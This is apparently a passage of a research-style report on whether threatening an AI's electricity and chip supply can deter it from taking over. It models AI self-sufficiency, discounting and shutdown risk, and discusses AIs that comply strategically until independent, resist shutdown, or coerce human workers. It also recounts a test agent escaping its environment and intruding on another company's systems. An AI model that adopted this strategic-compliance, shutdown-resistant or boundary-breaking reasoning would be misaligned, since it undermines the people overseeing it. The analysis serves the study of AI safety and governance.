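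Electricity would be the most urgent need. Power plants and transmission lines contain many parts that break, and someone has to make and install replacements. An AI population would stop at once without power, but would decline slowly without new chips. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip most AI systems run on, lasts about five to seven years. At that rate, roughly a sixth of the stock would fail each year.

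Making new chips is much harder than keeping old ones running. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists stages of production that cannot replace one another. The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC is central to advanced manufacturing and packaging, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns governments that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers depend on the same factory, memory supplier or region short of electricity. The same warning applies to an AI seeking independence.

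If making a chip requires ten stages, an AI that has mastered nine still cannot make one. Its reliance on the existing chip industry might therefore stay high for years and then fall abruptly when the AI masters the last stage. A stockpile makes the fall less abrupt, since an AI with several years' supply of chips can tolerate an interruption that would ruin an AI with no spares.

Raw materials come from all over the world. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot may do 99% of the work, but somebody has to be on site for the remaining 1%. Climbing telephone poles and threading cable through crawl spaces also require somebody on site. Because these jobs are so scattered, a small group of workers in one place could not do them all.

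Robots could do such jobs if there were enough of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. Most of these robots could do little useful work. The scarcest components are reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and existing supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, so capable AIs might expand production faster.

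The last requirement is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

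Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, which lack the fine touch and control of human ones. A prototype may also cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee expects companies to keep buying simple, specialised machines and paying people to carry parts to them and fix them.

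Lee and Cotra also disagree about how fast working technology spreads. Lee recalls visiting a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not widespread. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because AI companies and their suppliers have strong reasons to make chips faster and don't face the regulation that slows consumer products.

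On tacit knowledge, Cotra argues that companies will train AIs on the most valuable factory skills because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee doubts that replacing the staff of an existing chip factory would bring large profits, though he agrees that building more factories would. Cotra also thinks that very intelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and use something else, such as tiny machines based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find such a method but thinks it could take decades.

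The robot production figures don't settle the argument. If several million robots were enough, as Cotra suggests, factories could supply them in the early 2030s. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion, and making even 100 million would take a decade at 10 million a year. The higher production estimates also assume robots that can do most manual work, and Lee doubts such robots will exist soon. His examples show that physical technology often spreads slowly, but they come from businesses with thin profits and human managers, so they are weaker evidence about an industry that very capable AIs were trying to automate. A government could reasonably plan for either forecast, but it could not safely assume it had fifty years.

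### How the threat weakens as substitutes appear

A threat against infrastructure could lose most of its force before an AI becomes self-sufficient, because the first few substitutes the AI builds weaken the threat most. In the earlier example, complying is worth 10 to the AI, success 100 and failure nothing, and q is 0.9. When L is 0.9, the AI acts only if its chance of success exceeds 0.53. If it builds enough substitutes to bring L down to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.27. The threshold is 0.18 when L is 0.5, and 0.11 when L is 0.1.

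An AI can also be independent of the threatened systems but still depend on people. With a private power plant and a store of chips, it might keep running through a blackout for years while still needing human technicians. Conversely, a self-sufficient AI population might still run on the public grid. Destroying the grid would hurt it, but it could rebuild without human help, so it would lose only the time and resources spent rebuilding. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* points out that an AI that still needs a constant electricity supply remains open to attack through the grid even after it has seized control.

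Several weaker milestones come before full self-sufficiency. In one scenario Cotra and Lee discuss, AIs make all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out their instructions. Lee thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace people altogether, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra imagines millions of robots and perhaps only thousands of people, but Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AIs and wants researchers to track the number. Once it falls to a few thousand, an AI could manage with a small group it had coerced or won over.

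In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of any industry into three stages, according to what would happen if all the people in it disappeared:

- At *adequacy*, machines could just about keep producing something without them.
- At *parity*, losing the people would reduce output less than losing the AIs would.
- At *supremacy*, output would rise, because people would only get in the way.

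An AI population that had just reached adequacy in making chips and power could survive without people, but it would lose nearly all its output, so it would still have a strong reason to keep human workers alive and willing to work. It would no longer have that reason by the stage of supremacy.

A threat can also weaken without the AI replacing anything, because the AI may grow while the targets stay the same size. Suppose people can destroy infrastructure worth 50 to the AI. If success is worth 100, L is 0.5, but if success is worth 1,000, L is 0.05. Mohseni's model includes this effect by measuring the damage people can do to the AI as a fraction of what it could produce. People also have leverage in the model through what they supply to the AI. Suppose they need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and the AI doesn't care about them. If they can't damage the AI,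 a bargain can leave them that well off only if the AI could produce less than 80% of its full output without them. If the AI is fully independent, such a bargain is possible only if they could destroy more than 20% of its potential output. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

An AI that cares about people for their own sake goes on caring about them even when it no longer needs them for work such as mining copper. But Mohseni finds that a population of such AIs could change if variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Caring AIs would then persist only as long as developers, monitors or customers reliably penalised those variants.

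### Why an AI might comply until it is ready

Suppose the AI above puts its chance of success at 0.4. While L is 0.9, an attempt is worth 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 to it, which is less than the 10 it gets by complying. Some years later, it has its own power plants and L is 0.3. An attempt is now worth 40 × 0.73 = 29.2, so the AI acts, even though its goals and its chance of success have not changed. States have seen a similar pattern with terrorist groups that were deterred by a threat only for a time. How attractive the AI finds waiting depends on its patience.

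*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes this strategy from the AI's side. In most models, an AI either submits to human control or fights it. Potapov adds a third option, cooperating while building up an independent industrial base, perhaps in space. The AI would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools at first, then make more and more of them itself. Conflict would harm the AI most at the beginning, when it depended most on its suppliers, so a patient AI would have good reason to avoid it. Potapov stresses that the AI need not be benevolent to follow this strategy.

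Potapov sees some hope here, because early cooperation would give people more time to study and correct AI systems. An AI with a future in space might also have less interest in controlling the Earth. In the deterrence condition, S would then fall along with L. How far S fell would depend on whether the AI was content to leave, since an AI that wanted all available resources would still want the Earth's.

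Substitutes are also hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* argues that a conventional build-up of robots would be visible and open to attack before it was complete. Private power plants, large orders of spare chips and robots that repair other robots could be warning signs. But ordinary companies want the same things for commercial reasons, so a government would find it hard to distinguish an AI's bid for independence from normal business.

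### Agreements while power is shifting

If both sides can see that the threat is weakening, they have reason to worry about any agreement that depends on it. Using a bargaining model of war, Goldstein argues that an expected shift in power can prevent a peaceful deal that would benefit both sides, even when both know all the facts, because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

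A two-period example shows how. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have a 90% chance later. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and whoever won now would also control what was left in the later period. The resources are worth 1 in the first period and 3 in the second, because the second is longer. If humanity fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24. If it waits, the AI will be able to insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the later resources, leaving humanity at most 0.84. Even if the AI gave humanity everything in the first period, humanity would get only 1.84, so it does better by fighting now. Both sides would prefer a peaceful division that gave humanity 2.5 of the 4 units, but the AI cannot guarantee that it would honour it later.

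Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. A government watching an AI grow less dependent on the grid would face the same temptation. It might cut the power while an outage would still harm the AI, even though the AI had done nothing wrong. An AI that foresaw this would trust the government's promise of restraint less and might strike first.

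Goldstein thinks bargains that themselves shift power are especially hard to reach. An AI that agrees to have an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while one that people allow to improve itself becomes stronger. Rewards for good behaviour can also shift power. If an AI asked for its own power plant in return for cooperating, granting the request would make complying more valuable, but it would also lower L and weaken the threat behind the agreement. A reward that didn't help the AI survive a blackout would avoid this problem.

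Gradual shifts may be less dangerous. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents can bargain through a continuous shift in power by adjusting the terms as they go. If the AI's later chance of winning were 40% instead of 90%, humanity could get up to 3.04 from peace, compared with an expected 2.24 from war. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Mastering the last essential stage of chip production could cause a similar jump. Even a long series of peaceful adjustments could end badly for people because, as Mohseni points out, an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

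Trade might also reduce the danger, because an AI that benefits from the present arrangement has less reason to overturn it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights that corporations already have, such as holding property and making contracts. People and AIs could then build trust through many small exchanges that both sides would want to keep. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with legal rights might negotiate openly instead of hiding goals that conflict with ours. These proposals work by raising C. Salib and Goldstein concede that such rights are "not a panacea", and they set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans. Trade based on mutual need would stop restraining an AI at about the same time as threats against infrastructure would.

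To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, especially where AIs improve other AIs. A government could similarly keep AIs dependent on people by limiting how much of the electricity and chip industries AIs may run on their own. This would preserve the threat, but companies would have to give up the savings from automation, and a country that imposed such limits would worry about competitors that did not.

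### Reliance that rests on belief

L is the AI's own estimate of its loss, and the estimate may be wrong. AI Impacts argues that an AI could not be confident of running its whole supply chain until it had tested every part, and that people would notice those tests more easily than lies about its goals. A cautious AI might therefore keep treating people as essential after it could manage without them. An overconfident one might attack too soon, and then both sides would lose. One commenter objected that the argument overstates the difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. AI Impacts also acknowledges that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since only such an AI needs to survive for long.

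*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes giving an AI a worldview, called Simulation Theology, that would make it depend on humanity permanently. In this worldview, our universe is a simulation, and whoever runs it uses human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. If humanity died out or stopped producing useful data, the simulation would have no purpose and might end, along with the AI. The AI could not take humanity's place, because only human lives produce the kind of data the training needs.

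An AI that held this view would have a reason to protect people however many robots it had. It would also fear a blackout that killed many people, even if it had its own power supply. In Habdank's comparison, the AI weighs its gain from a harmful plan against the product of three numbers: how strongly it believes the worldview, how likely it thinks the plan is to bring intervention or the end of the simulation, and how much it values the simulation continuing. Suppose a plan would gain the AI 40, the chance of such a response is one half, and the simulation continuing is worth 1,000. If the AI gives the worldview a 10% probability, its expected loss is 50 and it holds back. At 5%, the expected loss is 25 and it goes ahead.

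Habdank argues that even moderate belief could be enough, because the AI has so much to lose and cannot know how much harm the simulation's creator would tolerate. But the AI can look for evidence of what the creator tolerates. Human history contains a great deal of harm, and Habdank accepts that none of it has ended the simulation. The AI might also think of other purposes for a simulation. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Habdank cites, argued that people who might be living in one should, all else being equal, care less about others. If the AI found several possible purposes about equally likely, their implications could cancel out.

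Habdank also notes that an AI could profess the worldview without holding it, and that new evidence or reflection could weaken its belief. Habdank wants developers to tell the AI that they constructed the worldview and that its central premise is unproven, but this honesty may keep the AI's belief too weak to restrain it. Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology, so its effect on behaviour is unknown. The proposed experiments would compare a model trained on the full worldview with models trained on only one part of it, such as an observer who sees everything, a threat of shutdown, or a plain statement that the AI's survival depends on human welfare. Habdank says developers should prefer the plain statement if it works as well as the full worldview. That statement is roughly true of today's AIs, but it would become false if AI became self-sufficient.

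## How time preference changes the effect of a threat

A blackout can harm an AI's plans by destroying something the AI needs or only by delaying them. How much a delay matters depends on how the AI compares rewards at different times. Economists describe this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. A more patient agent has a factor closer to 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a reward of 100 is worth 95 when it is a year away and about 36 when it is twenty years away.

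Reinforcement learning, which trains AIs with rewards, also uses discount factors. According to *Why wait?* (2026), researchers choose the factor mostly for computational convenience. It may therefore be weak evidence of how patient the finished AI will be. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes what a system learns to pursue from what training rewards it for, and the two can differ.

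### Delay and permanent loss

Suppose a takeover would bring an AI a constant stream of value forever. If the AI discounts at a yearly rate r, a reward t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). (Here r is the discount rate, not the chance of an unprovoked shutdown.) A blackout that stopped the stream for the first D years would cost the AI this share of the total:

L = 1 − e^(−rD)

A 20-year outage destroys 63% of the value of success for an AI with a discount rate of 5% a year, but only 0.2% for an AI with a rate of 0.01%. To take away half the value, the outage would have to last 14 years for the first AI and about 6,900 years for the second.

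Suppose instead that the government's response didn't affect the stream for 20 years and then ended it permanently, perhaps because the government destroyed the chip factories and the AI eventually ran out of spares. The share lost is then e^(−20r), which is 37% at a discount rate of 5% and 99.8% at 0.01%. The table applies both threats to the AI for which complying is worth 10, success 100 and failure nothing, with q = 0.9. Complying brings a similar stream a tenth of the size, so the discount rate doesn't change the ratio of C to S.

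| Yearly discount rate | L if the AI loses only the first 20 years | It acts if its chance of success exceeds | L if the AI loses everything after 20 years | It acts if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The least patient AI gives little weight to anything that happens after a 20-year outage, so it considers the outage almost as bad as losing everything. The most patient AI considers the outage a very small loss, but it would need to be almost certain of winning before it risked losing everything permanently.

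A real outage might begin some time after the takeover and eventually end. If it began after five years and lasted 20, an AI with a discount rate of 50% would lose only 8% of the value of success, because most of what it cared about would come before the outage, and an AI with a rate of 0.01% would lose only 0.2%, because most would come afterwards. This kind of threat works best on moderately patient AIs, since the loss is greatest, at 53%, for a discount rate of about 8%.

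Whether a loss is permanent also depends on whether the AI could rebuild without human help. If it could, even destroying every chip factory would only delay the AI.

### Goals that span billions of years

Some goals could concern the whole future of the universe. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers a utilitarian who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible and doesn't care when they are lived. If people could one day settle our local supercluster of galaxies, then on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A 20-year delay would lose more than 6 × 10²¹ potential lives.

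Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Lowering the risk that settlement never happens by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of even a billion years is 10 million.

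The same arithmetic applies to a paperclip maximiser that would, if it succeeded, spend a billion years turning galaxies into paperclips. A 20-year outage would cut the value of success by one fifty-millionth. If its chance of success were 50%, that loss would be about as bad for it as a fall in that chance to 49.999999%. A threat of delay is useless against such an AI unless the delay also lowers its chance of success. For example, people might use the blackout to retake control, which would matter a great deal to the AI.

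An AI with a vast, undiscounted goal would also be willing to wait a very long time before attacking. By complying for a century, it would forfeit only a ten-millionth of what it could gain, so almost any improvement in its odds of success would make the wait worthwhile. This kind of AI therefore has the strongest reason to comply while it builds its own power plants.

Even slight discounting greatly shortens the delay an AI would accept to protect its chance of success. An AI with a billion-year future that doesn't discount would accept a delay of 10 million years to avoid losing a hundredth of that chance. At an annual discount rate of 0.01%, it would accept only about 100 years, and at 5%, about ten weeks. An AI can therefore be extremely patient by human standards and still be far more sensitive to delay than Bostrom's utilitarian.

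Some delays also cause permanent losses. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that every nanosecond of delay puts some resources out of an AI's reach forever, because the universe is expanding. This loss is probably a tiny share of the total for an AI with a cosmic goal, but a much larger share if what the AI values will soon perish. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has more reason to hurry, since those people will die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this point and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe over time, but usually for no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime.

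Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure people who are alive today, and it values a later cure as much as an earlier one. Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live. If they died at a steady rate of one in 40 per year, about 39% of them would die during a 20-year outage. These deaths have the same effect as an annual discount rate of 2.5%, so a threat of delay could deter this AI even though it is not impatient.

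### When the gain comes first

Punishment usually comes after the crime, so an impatient agent may take the gain and ignore the punishment. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit of reward at every step, and an attack would immediately give it 5 extra units. Ten steps later, the government would retaliate by permanently ending the regular reward. If the AI's discount factor is γ, the retaliation reduces the present value of its reward by γ¹⁰/(1 − γ).

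With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is about 12 units, so the AI does not attack. With a factor of 0.90, the loss is about 3.5 units, and it attacks. The AI's decision changes at a factor of about 0.92. Even the more patient AI would attack if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 42%, because the expected loss would then be less than 5 units.

A similar pattern appears in experiments with language models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had AI agents play a repeated donation game in which they could gossip about each other, so an agent that refused to give could lose future donations. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more at higher discount factors (the values tested were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99). But the experimenters set these discount factors, so the results show only that the models could take a stated discount factor into account. They don't show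 how patient the models would be when pursuing their own goals.

Patience therefore strengthens threats of permanent loss. It also weakens threats of delay when the attack brings a lasting gain that the outage only postpones. If the attack brings a one-time gain, even a temporary outage can deter a patient agent. In the example above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would lose almost 20 units in a 20-step outage, far more than the 5 units it would gain from the attack.

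*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found that training AIs to be risk-averse made them impatient as a side effect. This could undermine deterrence, because an impatient AI might ignore a punishment that came ten years later.

### Saklakov's model of shutdown

In Saklakov's model, even a small risk of shutdown at every step can drive a compliant AI to rebel. The strength of its motive depends on its patience. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per step. Let s be the chance at each step that people permanently shut down a compliant AI, and let K be the AI's one-time loss of reward from confronting them.

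A compliant AI reaches the next step with probability 1 − s, so the expected value of complying is:

1 + γ(1 − s) + γ²(1 − s)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

If the AI confronts people, it pays K and gives up its reward for the current step. From the next step on, it earns 1 unit per step with no risk of shutdown. Confrontation is therefore worth:

γ/(1 − γ) − K

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step, these formulas give the values from the earlier example, 50.25 for complying and 99 − K for confrontation. The risk of shutdown acts like extra impatience, because the AI multiplies the value of each further step by 0.99 for time and by another 0.99 for the chance of surviving. This roughly halves the value of complying compared with discounting for time alone.

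More patient AIs have more reason to rebel in this model. If confrontation costs nothing, an AI rebels when its discount factor is above 1/(1 + √s), where s is the chance of being shut down at each step if it complies. This is a simplified form of Saklakov's threshold. When s is 1%, the threshold is about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would comply even if s were 50%, because complying would be worth 1.33 and confrontation at most 1.

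### Adding an outage to the model

Saklakov doesn't consider threats against infrastructure, but the model is easy to extend to them. If the only downside of confrontation is an outage of N steps, during which the AI earns nothing, confrontation is worth γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, an outage of about 68 steps is enough to make complying better.

With a discount factor of 0.999, complying is worth 91 and an undisturbed takeover is worth 999, so the outage would have to last about 2,395 steps to make complying the better choice. If a step is a month, the first AI would need to expect an outage of almost six years, and the second an outage of about 200 years.

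The more patient AI is harder to deter even when the government threatens permanent damage. The government would have to destroy 49% of everything the AI would earn after the takeover if its discount factor is 0.99, and 91% if it is 0.999. Patience makes permanent losses weigh more heavily, but a compliant AI already faces one, since a shutdown is permanent. The rule that patience strengthens threats of permanent loss therefore depends on compliance being reasonably safe.

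These figures also assume the AI is sure the outage will happen. If the AI with a factor of 0.99 puts the chance at 50%, the outage would have to last 417 steps to deter it. If it puts the chance below about 49%, even an endless outage would not deter it.

Removing the risk of shutdown works much better, since complying is then worth 100 and even a takeover that causes no outage is worth only 99. Reducing the risk also helps. At a risk of 0.1% per step, complying is worth 91, and an outage of 9 steps is enough to deter a takeover, down from 68. Saklakov suggests that international agreements and jointly monitored off-switches could help keep the risk low. But a government can't reduce it to zero without giving up the ability to shut down an AI that turns out to be dangerous.

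Saklakov also models the human side. People can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, they do better to shut it down, so trust is not stable. If it would lose by fighting, both sides can settle on trust and cooperation. A 100-step outage would make this possible by lowering the value of fighting to about 36, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. But the analysis assumes a fixed risk of shutdown, although the risk depends on whether people trust the AI. If the AI expected an early shutdown, cooperating would lose most of its value, and the same outage might no longer be enough to deter it from fighting.

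### What the model leaves out

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If the AI gave itself only a 75% chance of success, and failure was worth nothing, an outage of 39 steps would be enough to deter it, rather than 68. The assumption might be close to true for very powerful AIs, but it isn't for today's AIs.

The assumption that the AI's reward stays constant matters more. In the model, a takeover protects the AI's existing reward but doesn't increase it. Suppose instead that a successful takeover would raise the reward from 1 to 10 units per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, confrontation would be worth 990, while complying would be worth only 100 even with no risk of shutdown. Promising never to shut the AI down would remove its defensive reason to rebel, but it would still gain from a takeover. To deter it, the government would have to threaten an outage of about 229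 steps.

This AI also attacks when it is impatient. With a discount factor of 0.5, it attacks because complying is worth 2 and confrontation 10, although an outage of three steps would be enough to stop it. Bostrom found that discounting causes a similar reversal in the timing of superintelligence. It favours a later launch if life afterwards would be longer but no better, and can favour an earlier one if life would be much better.

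The shutdown risk and the cost of confrontation also never change in the model, so the AI has no reason to wait and either rebels immediately or never does. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting improved the AI's chances. *Why wait?* gives a general rule for such cases, which is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than it is discounted and to act when the two rates are equal. Suppose an AI discounts at 5% a year, faces a 2% yearly risk of shutdown, and has nothing to lose by trying. It would wait while its chance of success was growing by 10% a year and act once that growth slowed to 7%, the sum of the discount rate and the shutdown risk. A more patient AI would wait longer because its discount rate is lower.

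### Would most AIs resist shutdown?

Saklakov argues that almost any AI whose goals don't penalise harming people would have a reason to confront them. This seems to conflict with the model's own results, in which AIs that are impatient or face high costs comply. The argument relies on a theorem about Markov decision processes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). These processes consist of a set of states, the possible moves between them and a reward for each state.

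The theorem considers every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If one move leads to a region that contains a copy of all the options in another region, it is the better move in at least as many of the shuffled assignments as the move to the other region. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so it usually does badly in this comparison. For example, suppose an AI can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward over an endless future. If all the rewards are different, shutdown is the best choice in a tenth of the shuffled assignments.

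The result depends partly on patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the next state, so it gains nothing from having more options later. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise average reward, the limit of complete patience, tend to steer towards larger sets of final states. They only conjecture that agents with discount factors near 1 will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

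*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorem gives little reason to expect AIs to seize power. An AI can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity. The number of options also depends on how we describe them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that were how AIs behaved, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated AI would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, we can't infer much about what it will do from the number of states.

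Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes rank a crime highest, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. Likewise, designers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random.

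This is a good objection to the claim that almost all AIs would rebel, but it doesn't affect Saklakov's formulas. An AI that cared only about its own stream of rewards would still have reason to prefer 99 to 50.25. Whether training will produce such AIs is a separate question, which we can't answer by counting reward functions. We also can't assume that a capable AI will have good values, since it might understand why a takeover is wrong and not care.

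In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker version of the original claim. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, but we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, such as Saklakov's AI, which can never fail.

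Tarsney also points out that the theorems assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards from separate moments. Tarsney instead models agents that care only about the final outcome. An outage would deter such an agent only if it changed that outcome.

### Plans that an AI would later abandon

Each AI described so far discounts every further step by the same proportion, so its preference between two future rewards stays the same as they get closer. Miller and Yampolskiy stress that few other kinds of discounting have this property, and that economists adopted this standard kind because it was easy to work with. Under most alternatives, an agent has *time-inconsistent preferences*, meaning it will later disagree with the plans it makes now.

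In their example, an agent divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t, a simple form of *hyperbolic discounting*. On Monday, it considers a choice between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 units on Wednesday. The 16 units are worth 8 to it and the 30 are worth 10, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On Tuesday, the 16 units are available immediately and worth the full 16, while the 30 are worth only 15, so the agent takes the 16.

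The same reversal can undo deterrence. Suppose an AI could gain 16 units by attacking on Tuesday but would lose 30 in a blackout on Wednesday. On Monday, the loss outweighs the gain for the AI, so it sincerely plans to comply, but on Tuesday it attacks. A loss of more than 24 units would be enough to deter it on Monday, but on Tuesday the loss would have to be more than 32. A government that asked the AI about its plans in advance, or could read them directly, might therefore believe that its threat was severe enough when it was not. A loss of 30 would deter the AI if the blackout came on Tuesday, so a faster response could work better than a harsher one.

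An AI could also keep putting off an attack. If it would lose 16 units at once by attacking and gain 30 the next day, the AI would always plan to attack tomorrow and never do it. Miller and Yampolskiy describe the human equivalent, someone who sincerely plans to clean their room tomorrow but plays video games every day. They call such an agent "naïve" because it doesn't realise that its preferences will change.

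A "sophisticated" agent foresees the change and tries to constrain its future self. On Monday, the AI that plans to comply might welcome tighter human controls because they would stop it from making what it now considers a mistake. It might also rewrite its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest dividing each amount by 1 + t + m, where m is the time since the rewrite. If the AI made this change on Monday, on Tuesday it would still value the 16 units at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it would keep to its plan.

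Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not rewrite its preferences. Its developers might have prevented it, it might dislike changing its goals, or it might control its future self in other ways, such as leaving that self with fewer resources. It might also wait until it was free of human control, to avoid revealing that it could modify itself. People would then be least able to respond to the changes.

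We don't know how common such AIs will be. Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most forms of discounting are. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions, since training doesn't pick a form of discounting at random. Their warning that an AI could pick up inconsistent preferences from people is more convincing. Measuring an AI's time preference may not settle the question either, because *Why wait?* reports that discount rates are hard to measure precisely and that the measurements predict little about behaviour outside the laboratory.

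Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to give AIs time-consistent preferences if they can. This would make threats more reliable, because an AI that planned to comply would not change its mind just because an opportunity to disobey had come closer. But it would also make the AI better at carrying out long plans, including a plan to comply until it no longer needed the grid.

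## Indifference to what happens after the threat is carried out

A very patient AI loses little from an outage, but some AIs would lose nothing, however long it lasted. In the deterrence condition, C ≥ p × (S − qX) + (1 − p) × (F − qY), a threat works through X and Y, the losses that a shutdown would cause after a successful attempt and after a failed one. Five kinds of AI might not respond to such a threat:

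- **An AI that achieves its goal before the retaliation.** X and Y are zero.
- **An AI that cares only about its current task.** X and Y are zero for any shutdown that comes after the task ends.
- **An AI built to be indifferent to shutdown.** X and Y leave out the loss of its own running time.
- **An AI that already expects its worst possible outcome.** C and F are as low as they can go, so Y is zero and the AI risks nothing by acting.
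- **An AI that wants people to shut it down.** X and Y are negative if the blackout would stop it from running.

### Goals that end before the retaliation

Suppose an AI's only goal is to publish a secret document. It seizes a broadcasting system and sends the document to millions of people. A blackout an hour later would not undo this, so the AI has no reason to care about the blackout, even if it values the future as much as the present.

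Punishment would not set back an AI that wanted only to send the document, because nobody can undo the sending. An AI that wanted people to go on reading the document would need the networks to stay up. The government could still stop either AI by cutting the power before it finished, but that would be denial, which prevents the act, rather than punishment, which follows it. Announcing the threat might make the first AI hurry.

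In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one run of a task with its own rewards. An AI trained this way might come to care only about the reward in its current episode, so a threat would deter it only if it would take effect before the episode ended. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit an hour and could triple that by seizing a computer system, with no risk of failure. With six hours left, complying would earn it 6 units, so the threat of a shutdown within two hours of the seizure would deter it. With one hour left, the shutdown would have to come within 20 minutes, and close enough to the end of the episode, no government could respond in time.

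Some current systems may be closer to this indifference than to having long-term plans. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that a language model often keeps no memory between calls unless developers add it, and that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. The lack of memory is weak evidence about goals, though, since an AI could have goals for the future without remembering the past.

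DeBardeleben also describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while looking for solutions to the test. DeBardeleben interprets the agent as still pursuing the objective it had been given. If it cared about nothing else, a threat to shut down data centres a month later would have been irrelevant. But the intrusion took several days, so a threat to shut them down within hours might have mattered.

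An AI with a short horizon also has less reason to attempt a takeover, so it is most dangerous when a quick, harmful action would complete its task.

### An AI with nothing left to lose

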